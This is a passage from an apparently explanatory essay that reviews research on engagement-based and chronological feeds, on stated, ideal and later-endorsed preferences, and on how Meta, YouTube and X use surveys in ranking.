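If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet from the engagement-based feed would be angrier than 68% of the chronological tweets, but more welcome than only 52% of them. The average political tweet from the engagement-based feed would be more welcome than only 43%. Political tweets from that feed were also more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left readers with a worse opinion of it (−0.17).

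The same feed succeeded by Twitter's own measure, as the company's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their feeds for retention. But readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness (0.12).

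The study's benchmark is the stated preference participants gave right after reading each tweet. This is much closer to a considered judgement than a click, but it doesn't show whether the tweet informed or misled anyone, or whether the reader would give the same answer a week later. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. They may also have answered carelessly when rating the emotions in about twenty tweets, though using GPT-4 to judge the tweets instead gave similar results.

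The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline too, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction. It also led them to follow more right-leaning accounts, and they kept following those accounts after switching back, according to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*. The chronological tweets in the Twitter audit therefore probably reflected earlier algorithmic recommendations, which would make the two feeds look more alike.

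### What people picked when someone asked

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile, and readers felt happier and less angry after reading them.

But this feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about the same amount towards the other side. The feed that participants had asked for was pleasanter in large part because it left out people who disagreed with them.

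The small pool of tweets may explain some of this. Twitter had chosen about half of them because it expected them to get engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Many tweets also had equal ratings, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. Hostile content then fell sharply, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

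An earlier experiment on Facebook by Amanda Agan and co-authors, *Automating Automaticity* (2023), found the opposite. As Milli and colleagues summarise it, ranking posts by stated preference showed people less from their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. Agan and co-authors argue that people favour their own group most when they act automatically, so a recommender that learns from quick actions copies a bias that they would reject on reflection. With politics, people apparently stand by the bias when they have time to think, so asking them what they want may strengthen it.

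The study that prompted Nikita Bier's remarks about ragebait on X assessed the feed against people's values instead of their opinions of each post. According to Engadget, its 715 participants filled in an inventory of 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and X's feed tended to amplify posts that clashed with the values they reported. The researchers suspect that the feed's heavy weighting of replies is responsible, although replies make up less than 7% of interactions. However, a post that clashes with someone's values may still be worth reading, so this measure probably counts some useful disagreement as a fault.

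*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news, but in a mock feed they often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They blamed the algorithm for putting engagement before quality. When the researchers asked them to put together a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement.

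The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the four people who didn't have it. Reliability ratings measure the quality of a news source, which is only part of what a feed does for its reader. It is also easy to make high-minded choices for an imaginary stranger, because no real person will be bored by them.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can run experiments there without the company's help. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes one such experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, and randomly gave them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts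 by predicted engagement, imitating X and Meta, and another showed them chronologically. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the few extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts.

Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* stresses that this third feed made no judgement about content and only showed less from the accounts that engagement ranking over-amplifies. Northwestern's description also includes making toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because a company must define toxic posts before it can rank them lower.

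Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement-based feed came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which could make such posts seem normal. The diversified feed reduced toxic content, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

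Participants reported in weekly surveys how much they enjoyed the whole platform, which is the measure closest to welfare in this experiment. It captures more than a reaction to a single post, but people can enjoy a feed that misinforms them or keeps them up late. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to other networks.

The experiment shows that posts with high predicted engagement can make a feed nastier without making it more enjoyable. But it is less decisive than it first appears, because the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. A commercial feed that failed to increase engagement would normally fail its A/B test, so the researchers' version may have been worse at increasing engagement than the ones on X or Instagram. A more effective version might please or tempt people more.

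### What happens when people leave

Other researchers have paid people to give up a service completely. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which academics ran with Meta before the American election of 2020. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay away for just the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same study. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

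Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move the median user to the 52nd percentile. That is a little over a fifth of the effect of an average psychological intervention, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04 standard deviations, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Among women aged 18 to 24, the Instagram effect was 0.11 standard deviations. This result is worth following up, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

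Phone records show that people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and used all of that time on other apps. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found a larger shift to life offline in an earlier Facebook experiment, but relied on what participants reported. If the phone records are right, the newer experiment mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and the web, so it provides little evidence about life without recommenders.

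The newer experiment used three questions about mood to measure whether users were better off. This measure can miss benefits that don't make people cheerful, such as being well informed shortly before an election. The sample is also a problem, because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. Everyone in it had been willing to stop using the service for $25 a week, which excludes those who value it most.

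Deactivation removes friends, groups and event invitations along with the recommender, so it can't show which of these losses affected people's mood. Allcott and colleagues cite a study that found Facebook worsened students' mental health as it spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so a ranking algorithm can't have been the cause.

A Dutch study suggests that the type of service matters. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, Amber van der Wal and colleagues asked 479 teenagers about their social media use, well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends every day for 100 days. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, reports that for almost 60% of them, heavier use went with some worse outcomes and no better ones, while for about 14% it went with both. More time on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram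 generally went with worse outcomes. More time on WhatsApp and Snapchat, which people use largely to message friends, tended to go with better outcomes or no change. This pattern is consistent with recommended videos causing harm, but teenagers may also watch more of them on days when they already feel low.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

In an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical Facebook user wanted about $32 to give it up for a month. Yet the people who gave it up in 2020 felt slightly better. People may stay on Facebook because it is tempting, because it has benefits that don't show up in mood, or mainly because everyone else is on it.

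Suppose a student's well-being would be 10 if nobody on campus used Instagram. When everyone else uses it, her well-being is 7 if she does too and 4 if she doesn't, because she would miss the jokes and invitations. She would then pay up to 3 to keep her account, but she would also pay up to 3 for everyone, herself included, to lose theirs.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first on their own and then while other participants at their university were also being asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to receive, for all participants at their university to deactivate together. Students knew that the researchers might carry out their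 choices with real money, so they had reason to answer honestly.

| Average value of four weeks of the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user, if other students stay | $55 | $47 |
| To a user, if some other students leave | $39 | $37 |
| To a user, compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and non-users, compared with everyone leaving together | −$43 | −$9 |

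The average user gets $55 worth of benefit from a month of TikTok on the usual measure, which takes other people's behaviour as given. Yet the same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok gone from their campus. Non-users would pay even more, which suggests that other people's use makes them worse off.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports the students' reasons for staying on the platforms. Among Instagram users who wished Instagram didn't exist, 76% said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Among TikTok users who wished TikTok didn't exist, 40% said the same, and many others named entertainment or addiction. As a check, the researchers also asked about a maps app, and only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without it.

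Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. More than half of the Instagram users, and 40% of the TikTok users, did not put a negative value on having the app around. And while 60% of TikTok users would pay to remove TikTok from campus for a month, only 33% said in the survey that they would prefer a world without it. Some may like the idea of a month's break that everyone takes together but be sorry to lose the app for good.

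College students probably fear missing out more than older adults do, so the amounts may not apply to other users. Some of the researchers also founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take time off social media together, which gives them a stake in the conclusion.

The measure covers the whole service, so it can't separate the recommender from the network of friends. But it shows a weakness in every metric based on what one person does. The student in the example has thought about it and would still pay to keep her account. Her clicks, return visits and careful choices all count in Instagram's favour. She might even be glad to have seen the photographs of last night's party, because everyone else had seen them.

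Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a platform can gain users by making non-users worse off. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them. A recommender could do the same thing less visibly by choosing notifications about whatever a user would be most anxious about missing, which would increase both engagement and retention.

### Evidence that personalisation helps

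Most of this evidence concerns social media, and much of it concerns politics. Recommenders also help people find things in catalogues too large to search by hand, and the evidence on that use is more favourable. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and co-authors that compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller list shown to everyone. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Some people gained much more than others.

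Consumer surplus is also an imperfect measure of welfare, because economists usually infer it from revealed preferences, which are a more reliable guide to welfare for some choices than for others. Someone comparing bookshelves has time to think and will have to live with the result, so their purchase is probably better evidence of what is good for them than another twenty seconds spent watching a video.

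Even a deliberate choice can be a poor guide to what is good for a user when the effort comes before the experience. Uğurel and Yabe describe a diner who follows a recommendation to a popular restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and afterwards wishes they had gone to the café nearby. The visit looks like a success in the data. Uğurel and Yabe suggest that a recommender should estimate whether the outing will be worth the journey, and recommend something closer or nothing at all if it probably won't be.

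The gains from personalisation are compatible with the Twitter results. Replacing a list of bestsellers with recommendations that suit each person is a big change, and most people probably benefit. Companies then spend years testing small changes to a feed that is already personalised, and keep the ones that increase engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of videos that are both more fun and harder to leave, the early changes help the user and the later ones don't. A feed can therefore be much better than one with no personalisation and still be getting worse. Twitter's users gave its selections slightly higher ratings overall, but engagement ranking helped them far less than one would expect from the extra time they spent, and by their own account it did harm with politics.

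YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. These users may benefit most from recommendations, or they may have grown used to them. We can't tell which from a general question about feeds. It would help to ask them about particular posts some time after they had stopped scrolling.

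## What happens when a recommender is trained on what people say they value?

Few people will rate posts one by one, so a company that wants to use their judgements has to survey a small sample. It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and adds that prediction to the scoring formula. The company also has to choose what to ask, because recommenders trained on answers to different questions will differ. It can ask people beforehand what they would ideally pick, afterwards whether a post was worth their time, or whether they will come back.

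Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by stated preference, using ratings that each reader had just given. The recommenders in the studies below had to predict how users would answer.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

An ideal preference is what a person says in advance that they would ideally want to choose. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for ideal preferences and another for actual ones.

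The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each article, people rated how much they actually wanted to read it, how much they would ideally want to read it, and how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings of ten of the articles from the read-now and save-for-later answers on the other 42. With such models, new users would not have to state their ideals.

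The predictions were rough. The article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three of the ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random guess.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants went through the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. The researchers chose it either at random, by predicted actual preference, or by predicted ideal preference. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article from the ten instead. Whatever they chose, everyone read the recommended article, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who had accepted it.

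Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The table compares the two personalised kinds, using the 2,504 people for whom the two models had picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | Article chosen by actual preference | Article chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | **52%** | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading the article | **4.02** | 3.52 |
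| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | **3.91** |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | **4.26** |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | **4.00** |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | **3.48** |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | **$2.19** |

The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the actual-preference model's recommendations more but thought the ideal-preference model's recommendations did them more good.

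Three out of five people declined the article chosen by the ideal-preference model, preferring a random one. The experiment made them read the chosen article anyway, but on a real feed they would have scrolled past it. If the lowest "better off" rating means no benefit, and people who accept an article rate it like everyone else, the average benefit per recommendation is 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the actual-preference model and 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for the ideal-preference model, whose advantage nearly disappears. With "time well spent" ratings, the actual-preference model leads by 1.49 to 1.30. These estimates are rough and leave out what people do after declining, so they can't settle which model benefits people more, but a recommender that serves ideals has to get people to accept its suggestions.

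The benefits that would matter most to a company were the smallest. Willingness to use the service again rose by only 0.18 points, a quarter of the gain in feeling better off. The extra 35 cents a month that people said they would pay is hypothetical, because nobody had to pay it. Almost half of the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing.

Khambatta and colleagues selected the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much. Even so, the two models would have picked the same article for about half of the people in the training study. On an ordinary feed, the choice between actual and ideal preferences would presumably change the recommendation less often.

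When the models did disagree, the actual-preference model's choice was only slightly more tempting. In the training data, it scored 4 points higher out of 100 on actual preference than the ideal-preference model's choice, which scored 15 points higher on ideal preference. A large platform can predict temptation much better than this model did. Khambatta and colleagues expect better models to produce larger effects, which would presumably include a larger loss of clicks.

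The training data also suggest that people's ideal preferences are more alike than their actual preferences. Compared with giving everyone the single highest-rated article, personalisation raised the actual-preference rating by 6.6 points and the ideal-preference rating by 3.2. Feeds built on ideal preferences might therefore differ less between users.

The experiment's main limitation is that participants read one article and rated it immediately. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions has a reason to report feeling better off afterwards, whether or not they go on to save any money. The experiment also can't show whether people would keep opening an app that offered them pension advice every evening.

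### Three questions on Meta's video feed

Meta has tested survey questions on a much larger scale. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all Meta employees, compared three questions on the video feed of a large social media platform they do not name. In December 2024 and January 2025, users in 18 countries saw one of the questions on top of the feed right after a randomly selected video, whether they had watched or skipped it.

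The researchers then tested whether the answer helped predict if the user would come back the next day and watch more than a token amount. Their basic forecast already used the user's past 28 days of activity, activity that day, reaction to the video, and characteristics such as age group, along with facts about the video.

| Question added to the forecast | Number of answers | Correct forecasts, all users | Correct forecasts, users with little history |
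|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | **83.0%** | **76.0%** |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

One answer to a question about returning cut the number of wrong forecasts from 22 to 17 in every hundred. Answers about interests or whether the video was worth the user's time made no difference. Bakhshi and colleagues call the question about returning "Retentive Relevance" and conclude that it measures something the other two questions do not.

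That question asks people to predict exactly what the researchers wanted to predict, so its success isn't very surprising. People also know things about tomorrow that their viewing history doesn't show, such as that they have a long flight or have resolved to quit the app. An answer based on that knowledge improves the prediction but provides little information about the video.

"Worth your time" may have failed partly because of its wording. Cunningham and colleagues report from their workshop with platform staff that it is hard to get people to give anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" sets a low bar, so it doesn't separate a tolerable video from a very good one. YouTube once dealt with this problem by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

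Small changes in a question's wording can also change what people are judging. Staff at the workshop had often found that people gave significantly different answers when asked how angry a post made them and how angry they expected it to make others. The same was true when people were asked whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world.

### From a few answers to a ranking

Meta collected tens of thousands of answers to each question, but a large video feed makes far more recommendations than that in a day. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore used the answers to train a proxy model, which estimates the chance that a given user would say they were likely to return for more posts like a given video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as no, and dropped the neutral answers because including them made the model worse.

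The estimate then adjusts the video's existing score, according to three rules:

- If the estimate is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
- If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to how far below 0.38 it falls.
- Anything in between keeps its score.

Meta has not published the size of the boost or the penalty. Suppose the boost is 0.10 and the penalty is half of the shortfall.

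| | Existing score | Estimated chance of "likely to return" | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | **1.12** | 0.20 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = −0.09 | 1.03 |
| Football highlights | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Guitar lesson | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.10 | **1.10** |

The order reverses, though none of the adjustments is large. Meta set the upper threshold so that users would return for 80% of the boosted videos. It set the lower threshold more loosely, aiming to be right about 60% of the demoted videos, so users would have returned for about two in five of them.

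Most of the score still comes from engagement, and so does part of the adjustment. The proxy model's inputs include the main recommender's predictions of how the user will react, the user's past engagement rates and their negative feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues show that the survey answers contain information that likes, comments and watch time lack. But the proxy model can recover only the part of that information that its inputs predict, and the rest is available only for the few people who answered the survey.

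Recommenders may be able to predict only a small part of what people say they value. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still help a recommender that chooses among hundreds of videos for millions of people, but they are a weak guide to what any one person thinks of any one video. Engineers have several methods for learning from sparse survey ratings, and these methods matter even more when the ratings arrive weeks late.

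Meta ran a 14-day A/B test of the adjusted ranking. The study reports the changes as percentages in its results table but as percentage points in its text, and percentage points would make no sense for the number of sessions.

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% |
| Likes | +0.169% |
| Skipped videos | −0.188% |
| Reported content | −1.36% |
| Negative feedback of all kinds | −1.53% |
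| "Not interested" | −2.6% |

Sessions rose by three visits in every 10,000, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect. The fall in complaints is much clearer, and it counts in the method's favour because complaining takes effort. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that the method aligns user experience with the platform's growth. But they did not report asking users in the two groups whether their time had been well spent, so the only evidence on user experience is the fall in complaints and skips.

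Two weeks is also a short time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In the published version of Meta's study, Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish any longer-run value to users, though the subtitle is still "Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems". They wrote in their 2025 preprint that such feedback could align AI with users' "long-term interests and values", but changed this to "stated interests and values" for publication.

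### When return is the test of a question

If a company picks its survey questions by how well they predict whether users return, it will keep "Will you come back for more?" and drop "Was this worth your time?". Yet the second question is closer to endorsement, and it may be a worse predictor because it measures something other than whether users return, which is also what makes it valuable.

Suppose 100 people watch a video, and 30 of them say that it wasn't worth their time. The next day, 24 of those 30 return, and so do 56 of the other 70. Both groups return at a rate of 80%, so the answers don't help predict who comes back. But they do identify 30 people whose time the app wasted, 24 of whom would be counted as successes if the app measured only retention.

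This can happen because people return for reasons other than satisfaction. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the cliffhanger feed, the user also keeps coming back while the benefit shrinks almost to nothing. A compulsive user who answered Meta's questions honestly would say that the video was not worth the time and that they were very likely to return. A recommender trained on the answer about returning would show them more videos like it.

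Meta's result doesn't prove that many such users exist. Blunt wording would produce the same result, and so would the possibility that one video generally has no effect on anyone's plans for the next day. Meta could help clarify this by publishing how many people called a video a waste of time and came back anyway.

Training on people's answers to a question can also help a company keep its users, even when those answers don't help predict who will return. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the question about interests, which had not significantly improved the next-day forecasts. Facebook had previously used fixed rules to infer people's interests from their behaviour, and only 48% of the videos those rules identified as matching someone's interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63%, and it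 identified 66% of the videos that did match, up from 45%.

Facebook now uses the model's output in ranking Reels, its short videos. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says that retention also improved, but gives no figure, and that people saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular.

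The two results are compatible. The forecast is about which people will return, and one person's opinion of one video is weak evidence of that, whereas the A/B test measures what happens when everyone gets videos that suit them better. A company that wants to keep its users would therefore be unwise to reject a survey question on the forecast alone. "Worth your time" might also do well if Meta ranked by it and ran an A/B test.

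Even then, whether the question stayed would depend on retention. A question that made people happier with what they had watched but led them to visit less would also fail Meta's A/B test. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that several platforms had survey models that correlated with long-term retention and others did not, but that they knew of no clear public evidence. Meta's two studies have since provided some evidence, but only for questions that passed the test.

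A company may also choose a survey question to support a decision it has already made. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If they are right, Facebook had decided what it wanted to demote before it surveyed anyone, though this may still have been a good use of a survey.

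### Surveys at Facebook and YouTube

Platforms have used surveys in ranking for at least a decade. Facebook announced one such change in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016). In May 2019 it started to use two more surveys, which Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin describe in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019). One asked people to list their closest friends. Facebook looked for patterns these friendships shared, such as appearing in the same photographs or checking in at the same places, and used them to guess everyone else's close friends. The other asked whether posts were worth people's time. Facebook applied the answers first to links and then, that August, to photos and videos.

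In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer the "worth your time" question. This reduced views of misinformation by 12%, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Facebook also used the question to judge other changes. When it gave more weight to people clicking the X to hide a post, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory posts became 8 to 10% less common.

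In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), Gupta, a product director at Facebook, announced further surveys on whether posts were inspirational and which topics people wanted to see less of. Gupta argued that surveys gave a fuller picture than likes and comments because people mostly answered them outside their immediate reaction to a post. Bakhshi and colleagues, by contrast, asked their questions right after the video so that the user's emotional response would still be fresh. This reduces errors of memory, but someone who has just laughed at a prank answers while still amused. To measure endorsement, a company would want to ask after the amusement had worn off.

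At around the same time, a longer experiment was under way at Facebook. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes a collaboration between academics, advocacy groups and Meta employees in which volunteers' feeds respond to their feedback over several months.

Meta now publishes a list of the predictions that most affect the order of posts from a user's friends, groups and pages on Facebook. Facebook uses more than a hundred prediction models for this, and the listed predictions fall into three groups by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. The top group mostly predicts engagement, such as clicking, sharing, watching and reading comments. The survey-based prediction of whether the user will find a post worth their time is in the second group, along with the chance of a like. The list doesn't include the weights, so outsiders can't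 tell how often the survey-based prediction outweighs a predicted click.

The top group contains one prediction about what users say, which is whether they will want to see more or less from whoever shared the post. Facebook has buttons for this, and Meta reports that some people like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it.

YouTube went further and made surveys part of its main measure of success. In a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube explains that it relied on clicks until it noticed that people often clicked on a video and then didn't watch it. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people stayed up late watching random videos, and YouTube did not want them to regret it, so it began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It defined "valued watchtime" as time spent on videos that the viewer gave four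 or five stars.

Under this definition, the forty minutes the man spent watching strangers shout in car parks add nothing to valued watchtime, because he gave those videos two stars. The knife-sharpening video he watched adds six minutes if he gives it five stars.

Few viewers fill in the survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings, and it holds back some real answers to check the predictions. It hasn't published how the predicted ratings affect the ranking. One simple method would be to multiply the expected viewing time by the chance of a high rating. The car parks would then score 40 × 0.1 = 4 and the knives 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Length would still count for a lot, because a mediocre twenty-minute video with a 30% chance of a high rating would beat both with a score of 6.

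On news and science, YouTube overrides what viewers say they value by demoting videos that human evaluators identify as misleading. It points out that some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

According to YouTube's current help page, the recommender is meant to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The page lists survey responses among many other signals, including watch history, likes and shares, but doesn't give their weights or define long-term satisfaction. The survey in the 2021 post asks about single videos, so YouTube presumably measures long-term satisfaction in some other way, such as by whether viewers keep coming back.

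Platforms ask users about single items partly because broader questions rarely detect the effect of a change. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms already surveyed users about particular items, while two said they judged changes by asking how satisfied users were with the whole product. Most ranking changes moved overall satisfaction too little to detect. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" was one of the largest changes any feed has made, and in 2018 it increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found that it had made no difference to their general well-being after six months. Ranking changes can more easily shift users' answers about a single video, but those answers are a less direct measure of user welfare.

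### "Unregretted" time on X

In January 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that the platform's goal was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds", and that too much negativity was increasing the time people spent on X but not the time they didn't regret (quoted in Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*). This goal is close to endorsement, because an hour spent watching arguments would not count towards it if the user later regretted it.

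To pursue that goal, X would have to find out which seconds people regret. It could ask a sample of users about particular posts the next day and train a model on their answers, much as YouTube does with star ratings. X does not appear to have published such a survey, a definition of regret or a figure for unregretted time.

X has published figures for all the time people spend on it. In January 2024 Musk reported that people were spending an average of 360.7 billion seconds a day on X, or about 100 million hours. Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*, reports that Musk called the measure the "hardest to game" because bots that merely stay logged in don't add to it. But the measure counts time spent angry at a stranger the same as any other time.

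The scoring formula in X's public code has no term for regret either. The closest terms are the negative weights on "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, which only register users annoyed enough to press a button at the time. A user who reads an argument to the end and later regrets it has sent X only positive signals.

In June 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that X felt more aggressive than ever and that its algorithm encouraged this. Musk replied that X needed "a complete overhaul of the algorithm", as Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reports. In October 2026 Musk described two new models, one that predicts more accurately how long people will look at a post and another that finds posts they will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed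 how much these models will influence the feed. Reading to the end is better evidence of interest than a reflexive like, but people finish heated arguments as well as useful explanations. With the announcement, Musk shared a chart of the total time people actively spend on X, which did not separate out the time they don't regret.

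## How would a recommender built on later endorsement work?

The idea behind "unregretted" time is that a recommender should serve people's later judgement. A few engineers and researchers have been working on versions of it since 2019, before Musk's announcement.

### From a forum post to a design

In the 2019 forum post *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders should aim at a user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what the user would want to do with more information and more time to think. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggested approximations. A user might tell the recommender about a long-term goal, such as getting fitter, and it would then show slightly more videos that help. Or the service might send each user a monthly summary of how their time was divided between politics, sport, entertainment and education, and let them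 set their ideal division.

That ideal division is a preference stated in advance. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and colleagues (2021) kept the monthly summary but proposed asking for a judgement afterwards. Users would look back over a month of recommendations, take time to reflect, and rate how happy they were with them.

Stray and colleagues wanted an alternative to fixing problems one at a time, since each fix can cause another problem. For example, a company that optimises for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. A user's rating of the whole month could reflect either problem, even if nobody at the company had thought to look for it. But one rating covers thousands of items, so, like a Netflix subscription renewal, it provides little information about what the recommender should change.

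Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, considers later endorsement of individual items. It describes hypothetical feeds that are engaging in the moment and that people are still happy to have seen weeks later. Griffith, who built the job recommender, was responding to this note and counts the recommender as an early example, although its users were never asked whether they were glad.

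### The steps in Forethought's sketch

The system first collects candidates from several places: accounts the user follows, a queue of recommendations from other people, well-rated items on topics the user has asked about, and whatever is popular. It pays for access where necessary. Unlike a streaming service, it could suggest a film from a competing service or a newspaper article. It then rates each candidate on several dimensions, using the content itself and other people's reviews.

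A few days after a user sees an item, the system asks whether it was worthwhile. It can ask about only a small fraction of items. Someone who sees 300 items a day and answers five questions a week rates one item in 420.

The delay is the main difference from the surveys that platforms already run. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of it, on the grounds that the immediate experience is closest to true satisfaction. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) argues instead that immediate answers about regret may be less reliable, because people have to compare what they did with what they could have done and may need time for that. A service could test how much the delay matters by randomly assigning users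 to be asked after an hour, a day or a week.

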